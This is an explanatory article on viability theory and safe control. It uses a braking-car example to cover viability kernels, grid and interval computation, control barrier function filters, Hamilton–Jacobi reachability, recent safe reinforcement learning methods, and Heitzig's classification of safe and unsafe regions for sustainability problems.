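# Viability theory: keeping a controlled system inside safe limits

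## Viability kernels and capture basins: definitions, test and computation

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within given limits. Its central problem is to find the starting points from which someone steering the system can keep it inside the limits forever, and the actions that will keep it there. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed the theory from the 1970s on, with economics and biology in mind. Engineers later applied it to aircraft and robots, and other researchers applied it to fisheries and the climate.

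A car approaching a wall illustrates most of the theory. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed towards it in metres per second, and suppose that the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². At v = 10 and d = 8, the car has not hit the wall, so a check that only looks for a broken limit would find none. But a collision is already unavoidable, because stopping under full braking takes v²/(2·5) = 10 metres and only 8 remain. Even if the driver brakes fully from this moment, the car hits the wall after about 1.1 seconds at about 4.5 m/s.

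The pair x = (d, v) is the *state*, a full description of the system at one moment. The driver chooses the *control* u, here the acceleration towards the wall, anywhere from −5 (full braking) to +5. The *constraint set* K contains the acceptable states, those with d ≥ 0. The motion follows d′ = −v and v′ = u. Because the driver can choose u, a state determines only a set of possible velocities, F(d, v) = {(−v, u) : −5 ≤ u ≤ 5}. Here "velocity" means the rate of change of the whole state, so it includes the acceleration. A law of the form x′ ∈ F(x) is a *differential inclusion*. An ordinary differential equation is the special case in which F(x) contains a single velocity.

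The *viability kernel* of K is the set of states in K from which at least one choice of controls over time keeps the system in K forever. For the car, if v > 0, the kernel consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2·5). If v ≤ 0, every state with d ≥ 0 is in the kernel, because the car is standing still or backing away and the driver can keep it that way. The state (8, 10) is in K but outside the kernel.

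Replacing "at least one" by "every" gives the *invariance kernel*, the set of states from which every possible evolution stays in K forever. With the controls above it is empty, since a driver can always hold down the accelerator until the car hits the wall. Disabling the accelerator, so that u runs only from −5 to 0, leaves the viability kernel unchanged, but the invariance kernel then contains all states with v ≤ 0 and d ≥ 0. The viability kernel is the right one to use when a competent driver chooses the velocity from F(x), but if the weather or anything else outside the driver's control determines it, only starting in the invariance kernel guarantees that the state stays in K.

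A third set, the *capture basin* of a target, contains the states from which some choice of controls brings the system to the target in finite time without leaving K first. A state in the capture basin can still be unsafe. If the target is the strip of road within 3 metres of the wall, the state (8, 10) is in its capture basin because the car reaches the strip before it crashes. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016) prove in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* that if the target lies inside the viability kernel, so does its whole capture basin, because the driver can steer to the target and then switch to a control that is safe from there on. One target inside the kernel is standing still within 3 metres of the wall.

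### Origins

Viability theory began in 1976, but its mathematical core is older. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo proved a theorem on when the solutions of an ordinary differential equation can stay in a given set, and Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, builds the later results on it. Differential inclusions date back to work by Marchaud and Zaremba in the early 1930s, according to a historical note in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, describe the theory as a mathematical translation of the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*, with chance written as x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and necessity as x(t) ∈ K. Aubin set out the results in a 1991 monograph, also called *Viability Theory*, and the 2011 book serves as its second edition.

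Optimal control selects the course of events that minimizes a cost. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982), Aubin objected to treating every steered system this way, because it presupposes a decision-maker in charge of the controls, information about the future, and decisions made once and for all at the start. Economies and species have none of these, but they do have to respect scarcity and survive, so viability theory drops the cost and keeps the constraints. At the time, Aubin thought it was too early to apply the theory in the engineering sense.

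### The viability theorem

The definition of the viability kernel is awkward to check directly because it refers to all future time. The viability theorem replaces it with a test on the velocities at each state.

The test uses the *contingent cone* T_K(x) to define "pointing into K" in a way that also works at corners and edges. Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced this cone independently around 1930. A direction w belongs to T_K(x) if there are step lengths hₙ > 0 shrinking to zero and directions wₙ approaching w such that x + hₙwₙ lies in K for every n. This means that arbitrarily short steps from x, in very nearly the direction w, reach points of K. At an interior point of K, the cone contains every direction. On a smooth edge, it is the half-space of directions that point inward or run along the edge.

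F must also meet some regularity conditions. In the version given in *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions* (Aubin, 1988), each set F(x) has to be closed, bounded and convex. A small change of state must not make very different velocities available (upper semicontinuity), and velocities may grow at most in proportion to the size of the state, so that no evolution can reach infinity in finite time. An F that meets these conditions is called a Marchaud map. Convexity is less restrictive than it looks, because switching rapidly between available velocities has almost the same effect as using their average. For example, a driver who switches rapidly between full throttle and full brake moves almost as if coasting. *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory* (Aubin and Cellina, 1982) states that when F is Lipschitz (its change is at most proportional to the change of state),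 the original system can follow any evolution of the averaged system as closely as one likes.

Under these conditions, for a closed set K, some evolution from every state of K stays in K forever if and only if

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ at every x in K.

At each state, at least one available velocity must point into the set or along its edge. A set that passes is a *viability domain*; control engineers speak of a controlled invariant set. The corresponding test for invariance is

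F(x) ⊂ T_K(x) at every x in K,

so that all available velocities must qualify. It requires F to be Lipschitz. Where each state has only one velocity and one possible future, the two tests coincide, and what remains is Nagumo's theorem.

Most constraint sets fail the test, including K in the braking example. At d = 0 and v > 0, the distance shrinks at rate v under every control, so no available velocity points into K. Cutting K back until it passes the test gives the viability kernel. Aubin proves that, under the conditions above, K contains a largest closed viability domain, which may be empty, and that this domain is the set of states with at least one viable evolution. From a state in K but outside the kernel, every evolution leaves K in finite time.

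It is worth checking that the car's kernel passes. On its curved edge, where v > 0 and d = v²/10, consider the margin g = d − v²/10, the distance left over after a full stop. Its rate of change is

g′ = −v − (v/5)·u = −(v/5)(5 + u).

For any braking weaker than 5 m/s², this is negative and the state leaves the kernel. At u = −5 it is exactly zero, so full braking just satisfies the test. The state's velocity is then tangent to the kernel's boundary, and the state follows that curve to d = 0, v = 0, where the car is stopped with its bumper against the wall and can remain.

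This calculation also yields the *regulation map*, which assigns to each state x of the kernel the set R(x) of controls that pass the test there, i.e. those whose velocity lies in the contingent cone of the kernel at x. In the interior, R(x) contains every control from −5 to +5, but on the curved edge it contains only −5. An evolution that starts in the kernel stays in it as long as its control belongs to R(x(t)) at almost every moment t. Passing the test at a single instant is not enough. At the point d = 0, v = 0, the edge of the kernel is parallel to the v-axis, so even u = +5 passes the test at that instant, but holding it for any length of time drives the car into the wall. A computer that selects a control and holds it for a tenth of a second has to allow for this.

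In most states, the theory leaves the choice of control to other considerations. Aubin saw this as a model of how institutions and organisms behave, keeping the control inherited from the past until the boundary forces a change. If no suitable control exists at that point, their only other option is to enlarge the constraint set. A driver following this rule would cruise until d = v²/10 and then brake as hard as possible, which is viable but abrupt. Aubin and Cellina guarantee a control that varies continuously with the state only under additional assumptions, including that K and the set of controls are convex and bounded and that the velocity is affine in the control (a constant part plus a part proportional to u).

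### Computing the kernel on a grid

Few systems have a viability kernel given by a formula as simple as d ≥ v²/10. Patrick Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Approximation of the viability kernel*, showed how to approximate the kernel numerically by replacing continuous motion with small time steps. Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, describe the procedure in a form that can be programmed directly. The algorithm covers K with a grid in which every state is within a distance h of a grid point, and uses a short time step Δt and a finite list of controls. For each grid point x and control u, it calculates the system's position after one step, x + f(x, u)·Δt, where f(x, u) is the velocity. Every grid point close enough to that position counts as a successor of x. The algorithm then deletes all grid points that have no successor under any control.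 This may leave other points without a successor, so it repeats the deletion until no more points are removed, which must happen eventually because the grid is finite. The remaining points are the viability kernel of the discrete system.

A small version of the braking problem can be worked out by hand. Let d be a whole number from 0 to 6 and v a whole number from 0 to 3, which gives 28 states. In each step the driver changes v by at most 1, and then the new v is subtracted from d. A state with d below 0 is a crash.

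| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 3 | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| v = 2 | round 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| v = 1 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| v = 0 | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |

Round one removes the state (d, v) = (0, 2) because even after braking to v = 1 the car would be at d = −1. It removes (0, 3) and (1, 3) for the same reason, as braking from 3 still leaves a speed of 2. Every other state has at least one successor on the grid. Round two removes (2, 3), because braking leads to (0, 2), its only successor on the grid, which round one deleted. Round three changes nothing. The state (3, 3) survives through the sequence (1, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0). The final kernel has 24 states.

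The computed kernel is correct for the grid game but too generous as an approximation of a real car. For a real car that brakes at 1 unit of distance per step squared, the kernel is d ≥ v²/2, which requires d ≥ 0.5 at v = 1, d ≥ 2 at v = 2 and d ≥ 4.5 at v = 3. Four of the 24 surviving states violate this: (0, 1), (1, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 3). They survive on the grid because the coarse step lets the speed drop by a full unit before the car moves.

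In Saint-Pierre's algorithm, the position calculated after one time step Δt almost never coincides with a grid point, and the straight-line step deviates a little from the true curved path. Requiring an exact match would therefore delete states that are in fact viable. Instead, the algorithm counts as successors all grid points within h + (M·l/2)·Δt² of the calculated position, where M bounds the speed of the system and l limits how quickly velocities change from one state to the next. The first term covers the gaps in the grid and the second covers the error of the straight step. With this allowance, the result converges to the true kernel from outside as h and Δt go to zero in a suitable proportion. At any finite resolution, as Kittel and colleagues point out, the approximation generally contains points that do not belong to the kernel.

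For safety, overestimating the kernel is worse than underestimating it. A controller that relies on too small a kernel brakes earlier than necessary, but with too large a kernel it will at some point accept a state from which a crash is certain.

Opinions differ on whether capture basins suffer from the same defect. The grid procedure for them works in the opposite direction, starting with the target and repeatedly adding the states that have a successor in the set so far. Kittel and colleagues call this an approximation from the interior, but Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin (2011), in *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis*, warn that conventional methods may include states that cannot reach the target. The warning seems justified when the procedure uses the enlarged set of successors. A state then counts as captured if some point *near* its calculated successor is captured,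 and these small errors can add up even though the set grows outward from the target.

### Bounds from both sides

One remedy is to compute with whole regions of states. Interval methods divide K into boxes, such as all states with d between 7.9 and 8.1 and v between 9.9 and 10.1. Interval arithmetic then carries a lower and an upper bound through every operation, accounting for rounding errors, so that the bounds enclose all evolutions that start in the box.

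The algorithm of Monnet and colleagues sorts boxes into an inner set and an excluded set. A box joins the inner set if some control provably takes all of it into the inner set without leaving K on the way. It joins the excluded set if, under every possible control, all of it provably ends up outside K or in boxes already excluded. If the algorithm can prove neither, it halves the box and tests each half. In the braking example, the box just mentioned is excluded, because its slowest car needs 9.8 metres to stop and its most distant one has only 8.1. If d instead ran from 10.5 to 10.7, the whole box would be safe, because the fastest car needs only 10.2 metres. With d from 9.9 to 10.1, the box contains both safe and unsafe states, so the algorithm has to divide it. The true kernel always contains the inner set and never overlaps the excluded set, so a controller that stays within the inner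 set relies only on states proven safe.

To start the inner pile, Monnet and colleagues look for a smooth function V such that the region V ≤ 0 lies in K and, at every point of its edge, some control pushes the state strictly inward. Such a region is a viability domain by the theorem above. The car's full kernel would not qualify, because on its curved edge even the best control only moves the state along the boundary. Assuming weaker brakes solves this. On the edge of the region d ≥ v²/8, which corresponds to braking at 4 m/s², a moving car that actually brakes at 5 m/s² moves strictly inward.

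The test case is a car on a hilly stretch of road with a cliff at either end. The position must stay between 0 and 12 and the speed between −6 and 6, and the engine is weak compared with gravity. Finding the starting regions, which lie around resting points on the hilltops and in the valleys, took 10 seconds on an ordinary processor. The full computation, which classifies boxes with certainty, took 1 hour and 23 minutes at a precision of 0.1, even though the system has only two state variables. It still left a band of undecided boxes between the two decided groups.

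### The curse of dimensionality

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid has 10,000 points for two variables, a million for three and a trillion for six. A rigid flying body such as a drone has twelve state variables (position, orientation and the rates of change of both), so its grid would need 10²⁴ points. Computing time and memory also grow exponentially, because the algorithm has to examine the successors of each point under each control. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

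*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) gives an idea of the practical limit. It computed kernels for small self-driving race cars on grids of about 65 million and 157 million points, and the larger grid reduced the spacing by only a quarter. About 35 percent of the grid points in K belonged to the viability kernel. From the rest, which also satisfied the constraints, every control would eventually take the car out of K. The paper also computed the discriminating kernel, a more cautious set from which a control can keep the system in K even against an adversary. This set was smaller than the viability kernel and approached it as the grid became finer, but came close only on a relatively fine grid.

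Several refinements reduce the memory or computation required. Guillaume Deffuant and co-workers trained a machine-learning classifier on the surviving and deleted grid points, which describes the boundary compactly instead of listing every point, but the classifier still needs the grid as its input. Interval methods save computation by leaving large boxes undivided wherever a proof succeeds early, though the computation they need still grows exponentially with the number of variables. For systems with many variables, Monnet and colleagues refer to methods that exploit special structure, such as linear or polynomial dynamics. Control barrier functions avoid the grid by starting from a safe set that the engineer proposes, which may be considerably smaller than the kernel.

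## Control barrier functions and safe reinforcement learning

Keeping a running system inside a known safe set requires checking its controls many times a second. Engineers call a component that does this a *safety filter*. A driver, a planning program or a learned policy proposes a control, and the filter passes it on unchanged unless it would take the system out of the safe set. In that case, the filter replaces it with a nearby control that keeps the system inside. One widely used kind of filter relies on a *control barrier function*. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the form it uses with cruise control and lane keeping in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

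### The barrier condition

The engineer starts with a smooth function h that is non-negative exactly on the proposed safe set. Let ḣ(x, u) be the rate at which h changes in state x under control u. Then h is a control barrier function if at every x some available u gives

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces αh with any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.) With α = 1 per second, a system with a margin of 10 may lose margin at a rate of at most 10 per second. With a margin of 1 the limit is 1 per second, and at the edge of the set the margin may not shrink at all.

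At the edge the condition therefore reduces to ḣ ≥ 0. If the gradient of h is not zero there, some available velocity points into the set or along its edge, as the viability theorem requires. The set h ≥ 0 is then a viability domain, and if it lies in K, it also lies inside the viability kernel, though it may be much smaller than the kernel. For the car that brakes at up to 5 m/s², h = d − v²/5 is also a valid control barrier function, but at 10 m/s its safe set begins 20 metres from the wall, while the kernel begins at 10 metres.

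Control barrier functions restrict the controls in the interior of the set as well as at the edge, although the viability theorem concerns only the edge. A filter that acts only at the edge has to switch abruptly, and the control may then chatter. Earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the set. With h = d − v²/10, this would force the car to brake fully at any distance from the wall, because every weaker control reduces the margin. The term −αh relaxes the requirement far from the edge. In *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work in viability theory, which used the special case ḣ ≥ −h. They also state the converse that if some control law keeps the system in a closed and bounded set h ≥ 0, then h satisfies the general condition on that set, again provided that its gradient does not vanish at the edge.

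The filter itself solves a small optimization problem at each moment. If k(x) is the proposed control, it selects the u that

minimizes ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

When the velocity is affine in the control, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Controllers that solve such programs have run at 200 to 1,000 updates per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. The engineer can add motor or brake limits as further linear constraints. The engineer can also add performance goals, such as holding a set speed, as soft constraints that the program relaxes when they conflict with safety.

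For the car, take h = d − v²/10. With ḣ = −(v/5)(5 + u), as in the previous section, the barrier condition for v > 0 becomes

u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

At v = 10 and d = 20, the margin is h = 10. With α = 1, the condition is u ≤ 0, so the filter forbids accelerating but lets the car coast. With α = 0.5, it requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more. The table gives the largest acceleration the filter allows at 10 m/s, and negative numbers mean braking.

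| Distance to the wall | 40 m | 30 m | 20 m | 15 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | +5 (no restriction) | +5 (no restriction) | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| α = 0.5 | +2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −3.75 | −5 |

At 10 metres both settings require full braking, because the state is on the edge of the kernel. The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. If a driver wants to hold 10 m/s, the filter first intervenes at a distance of 10 + 10/α metres, which is 30 metres for α = 0.5 and 11 metres for α = 10. With a very large α, the filter approaches the rule of braking only at the boundary.

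### When the brakes have limits

Setting h = d does not work for the car, even though the constraint is only that the distance d stays non-negative. The derivative ḣ = −v does not contain the control u, so the barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd. In any given state, either every control satisfies this condition or none does. The filter therefore allows any control while v ≤ αd, and its program has no solution once v exceeds αd.

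A common fix is to apply the condition twice. With both constants equal to 1, the engineer defines a second function e = ḣ + h = d − v and requires ė ≥ −e. This brings in the acceleration and gives u ≤ d − 2v. At v = 10 and d = 10, both h and e are non-negative, so the state counts as safe, but the filter requires braking at 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. Ames and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their construction for such cases may fail when the controls have limits, and called the design of barrier functions under such limits an open question.

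The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues describes one way around this. The engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre that the system can perform, such as hard braking or swerving, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin that would result if the manoeuvre started now and continued forever. For the car with full braking, this margin is d − v²/10. With gentle braking at 2.5 m/s², it is d − v²/5, which gives the smaller safe set mentioned above. A better manoeuvre therefore lets the filter use more of the kernel.

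Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained the manoeuvre instead of designing it by hand. Their learned policy only has to bring the system into a small region around a resting point, where a simple controller that is proven safe takes over. The safe set consists of the states from which the policy reaches that region in time without leaving K, and the filter checks this by simulating the policy forward. On lane keeping with a simple vehicle and on loops flown by a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, the method had no safety violations and outperformed all baselines. The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known.

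### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

A fixed manoeuvre gives a margin that the system can certainly achieve, but another manoeuvre might do better. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability considers all of them. Let ℓ(x) be a margin that is non-negative exactly on K, such as ℓ = d for the car. The *value function* is the best achievable worst future margin:

V(x) = sup over controls of the minimum over future times t of ℓ(x(t)).

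*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) gives this formula for a finite horizon. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) proves that the set V ≥ 0 is exactly the viability kernel for that horizon, meaning the states from which some choice of controls keeps the system in K up to the horizon. If the horizon is too short, an unsafe state can appear safe. At d = 8 and v = 10, a crash is unavoidable but slightly more than a second away, so a one-second horizon ends before it and gives V = 0.5. With an unlimited horizon V is −2, because the car would need 2 more metres to stop.

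The value function contains more information than the set. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the function's magnitude is a safety margin and its gradient gives the locally best direction of escape. For the car, V equals d − v²/10 whenever v > 0, so the barrier function used above is the value function for those speeds. In general, V can have kinks, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good, whereas a conventional control barrier function must be smooth.

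The usual method for computing V works backwards from the horizon. At each grid point, it takes the smaller of the present margin and the best value reachable in one short time step. This resembles the deletion procedure for the viability kernel, but it stores a number at each point instead of a yes or no. It also suffers from the same curse of dimensionality. Control barrier functions avoid this problem because checking a proposed h is easier than finding the largest possible safe set. A value function also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that enters a new room needs a new V. *DeepReach* (2020) approximates V with a neural network to handle more state variables, but the network's errors shift the computed boundary between safe and unsafe states.

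### Disturbances

So far the driver has known exactly how the car responds. Suppose a slope or a wet road can add an acceleration w of up to 1 m/s² in either direction, so that v′ = u + w. Reachability analysis treats this as a zero-sum game in which the controller maximizes the worst future margin and the disturbance w minimizes it. The states with V ≥ 0 in this game form the discriminating kernel from the previous section.

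For the car, the worst disturbance always pushes towards the wall, which leaves only 4 m/s² of effective braking. The safe set shrinks to d ≥ v²/8, so at 10 m/s the driver needs 12.5 metres instead of 10. The filter also becomes stricter well inside the safe set. With h = d − v²/8, α = 1 and the worst w, it requires braking at 2 m/s² at v = 10 and d = 20, where it previously let the car coast. The guarantee holds for every disturbance up to the assumed bound, but not for larger ones.

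Barrier functions offer some protection against errors that nobody has modelled. If a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition ḣ ≥ −αh requires it to rise, so the filter steers the system back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to perturbed dynamics. But the system can recover only if the available controls are strong enough to raise h. With h = d − v²/10, a car 9 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has h = −1, and full braking merely holds h at that value until the car crashes. With h = d − v²/8, a car 12 metres from the wall at the same speed has h = −0.5, and full braking without a disturbance raises h at 2.5 metres per second. It is therefore sometimes worth using a safe set smaller than the kernel, even though this excludes some viable states.

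If the noise is unbounded, there may be no state from which the system stays safe forever, and the best possible guarantee is a small probability of failure over a limited time. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) uses a different kind of barrier function, B, which is low at the start and high in unsafe states. If B is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and its expected value rises by at most c per step, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν. With η = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and ν = 1, the bound is 2 percent for 100 steps, but for 10,000 steps it is 101 percent, which gives no information. When the dynamics are unknown, the paper's algorithm estimates B from data, and the estimate converges to a true barrier function as the amount of data grows.

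### From expected cost to the kernel

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state, by trial and error to maximize the expected total reward. The usual way to add safety is a constrained Markov decision process, which assigns a penalty to unsafe events and limits the expected total penalty (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*). This is weaker than requiring the system to stay in the viability kernel. If the penalty for a crash is 1 and the limit is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred meets the constraint. The penalty also comes late, since a crash becomes unavoidable when the car crosses d = v²/10, but the learner receives no penalty until the car hits the wall.

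A barrier-function filter can enforce safety at every step while the policy learns. Kushwaha and Biron identify two unsolved difficulties: the filter's program may have no solution, and the system may deadlock, staying safe but making no further progress. Three recent studies use the viability kernel to get closer to safety at every step without requiring an engineer to write a barrier function.

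Many reinforcement learning algorithms use entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. A parameter called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) noticed that near constraints, the bonus also tends to keep a policy away from states with few viable actions. A policy that uses only viable actions can have an entropy of at most ln n in a state with n such actions, which is 1.39 for four actions and 1.10 for three, so states with fewer viable actions give a smaller bonus.

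The policy has no list of viable actions, so training subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the system enters a failure state. Massiani and colleagues prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and there are finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty makes the probability of each unviable action as small as desired. Always taking the most probable action is then safe. They don't prove a similar result for robustness to noise, which they measured on two simulated robots.

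One robot was a pendulum that started upright and earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it. Falling to 90 degrees counted as failure. There was no noise in training, but in the tests random noise disturbed the motor command, which ranged from −2 to 2. With noise of up to 1, policies trained at temperature 0.1 avoided failure in 16 percent of episodes, compared with 96 percent at 0.2 and 100 percent at 0.3. Each figure is an average over 25 training runs. The other robot was a one-legged hopper, whose commands ranged from −1 to 1. With noise of up to 0.5, its success rate rose from 31 percent at temperature 0.1 to 95 percent at 0.9, then fell to 83 percent at 1.0. Some of the hoppers trained at high temperatures had learned to stand still.

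These comparisons are between temperatures and don't include other safe-learning methods. The algorithm uses the simulator in place of an explicit model. The proof doesn't cover a real robot that differs from the simulator, and the experiments tested only noise in the commands, not a changed weight or worn joints.

Massiani and colleagues let the policy fail during training. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid failures during training as well. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the dynamics from initial data, using several neural networks whose disagreement indicates where the model is unreliable. It then trains a safety filter entirely in simulation, using this model, to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. Like the quadratic program above, the filter moves each proposed action to the nearest one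 that satisfies a linear constraint, but here the constraint is learned. As the filtered policy collects new data, the reliable region grows and the filter can become less restrictive.

Dyna-SAuR targets a probabilistic, finite-horizon version of the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The test tasks were a cart with four state variables, which has to balance a pole and reach a goal at the limit of the permitted region, and a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost, DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting with a simulator, and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based learner without safety measures. Over ten training runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures than any baseline, and at most one failure per run on the cart.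 It earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker, but Infoprop-Dyna earned more on both.

Eisele and colleagues measured the low failure rate but do not prove that the trained filter achieves the probability 1 − δ in the definition. They state that safety carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the region treated as reliable. Disagreement between the networks reveals some errors, but if all the networks make the same mistake, the filter will allow actions that lead to failure. On the walker, the reliable region also grew slowly and performance stagnated.

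Sometimes even supervised exploration is too dangerous, and only a fixed record of past behaviour is available. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) adapts the deletion procedure for grids to this setting. Its method, MoViL, starts with the set of all states that satisfy the constraints. In each round, it labels a recorded transition as positive if no violation occurred and the next state belongs to the current set, and trains a neural network to predict these labels. It then removes states whose predicted probability is too low, unless the record contains a long enough safe continuation from them.

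Wang and Zhang prove that the exact version of this recursion converges to the viability kernel. They also prove that the learned version's result contains only viable states if the transitions are deterministic and the network's error stays below a set bound at every state in every round. The result also retains every region where the recorded behaviour was likely enough to stay. Nobody can check the error bound at every state of a realistic system, so in practice the guarantee depends on measurements.

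The most direct measurement used a vehicle that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle. Wang and Zhang compared the set learned by MoViL with a Hamilton–Jacobi solution on a grid of about 331,000 points. The overlap between the two sets, as a share of their union, was 99.3 percent. MoViL trained in 46 seconds, while FVI, which is given the dynamics, took about 50 minutes and reached 99.1 percent. A third method, FISOR, reached only 94.5 percent, but it did best on the error that matters more for safety, which is accepting unviable states. FISOR accepted none of them, whereas MoViL accepted 0.42 percent.

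The policy tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and nine driving tasks, with six baselines. MoViL and the baseline GSCO stayed within the cost limit on all 17. With the limit scaled to 1, MoViL's average cost was 0.04 on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks. GSCO's was 0.07 and 0.15, and it earned less reward than MoViL on both sets of tasks. Some baselines earned more reward than MoViL, but their average costs were above the limit. An average of 0.04 still means that violations occurred. One reason may be that when the proposed action fails the viability check, MoViL takes the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost, even if that action would also fail.

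MoViL relies on recorded data instead of a model, and the data can be wrong. If the data lack a safe manoeuvre that the system could perform, the method discards viable states and becomes too cautious. Data that include manoeuvres the system can no longer perform are dangerous. For example, if a car's brakes have worn since the data were collected, the network will still classify as viable some states from which the car can no longer stop.

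## Sustainability: Heitzig's map of safe and unsafe regions

A fishery poses a viability problem like the car's. The fish stock has to stay large enough to reproduce, and the catch large enough to support the people who fish. A stock can be above its minimum and still lie outside the viability kernel if even the smallest acceptable catch exceeds what the stock regrows each year.

The usual economic approach combines fish, income and everything else that matters into one welfare function and maximizes it over time. The answer depends on the weights in the function and on the rate at which it discounts the future. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, point to two established climate-economy models whose results differ widely, mainly because of their discount rates. Viability theory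 needs only limits. These are value judgements too, but people who disagree about how much income a tonne of fish is worth may still agree on a minimum for both fish and income.

Oubraham and Zaccour (2018) review about 80 applications to ecosystems, climate change and forestry in *A Survey of Applications of Viability Theory to the Sustainable Exploitation of Renewable Resources*. In a later thesis, Oubraham (2021) studied the restoration of farm soils, with minimum soil quality and farm income as the limits. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) draws on Aubin's books to discuss the sustainability of the whole planet, but it is a conceptual note with a toy numerical example and no new data.

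### Default dynamics and management

The viability kernel includes states that stay safe only if someone keeps intervening forever. In environmental policy it matters whether the effort can ever end, because governments change and budgets run out. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) therefore treats one control as the default. The *default dynamics* are how the system moves when nobody intervenes, and *management* is the use of any other control. Jobst Heitzig, who later worked on AI agents, developed the framework with colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

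The paper compares the system to a boat on a river that flows through sunny and dark stretches. The sunny stretches are the constraint set K. The boat drifts by default, and the crew can row, though not against the strongest currents. The main regions of the river are these:

| Region | What is possible there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays within the limits forever without management. |
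| Glade | Management is necessary for now, but it can bring the system to a shelter without breaking a limit. |
| Lake | Management can keep the system within the limits forever. It can also bring the system to a shelter, but only by breaking a limit on the way. |
| Backwater | Management can keep the system within the limits forever, but no route leads to a shelter. |
| Eddy | The system can return within the limits again and again, but cannot stay there. |
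| Abyss | The system may be within the limits now or for some time later, but eventually leaves them for good. |
| Trench | The system is outside the limits and can never return. |

From the remaining states, the system cannot stay within the limits now but can still reach a shelter or a backwater later.

Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together make up the viability kernel. Kittel and colleagues, in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, express them with kernels and capture basins. Let Viab(K) be the viability kernel with all controls, and Viab₀(K) the kernel when only the default is available. Let Capt_K(shelter) be the capture basin of the shelter by routes inside K, and Capt(shelter) the larger basin that also allows routes outside K. Then

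shelter = Viab₀(K)

glade = Capt_K(shelter) − shelter

lake = (Viab(K) ∩ Capt(shelter)) − shelter − glade

backwater = Viab(K) − Capt(shelter)

where the minus sign removes one set from another. For the car, if coasting is the default, the shelter consists of the states with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ 0. The rest of the kernel is a glade, because the driver can brake to a stop and then do nothing.

Heitzig and colleagues originally defined the regions without their edges, so that a tiny disturbance cannot push the system out. A car exactly on the curve d = v²/10 is in the glade by the formulas above but not by the original definition, because the slightest push makes a crash unavoidable.

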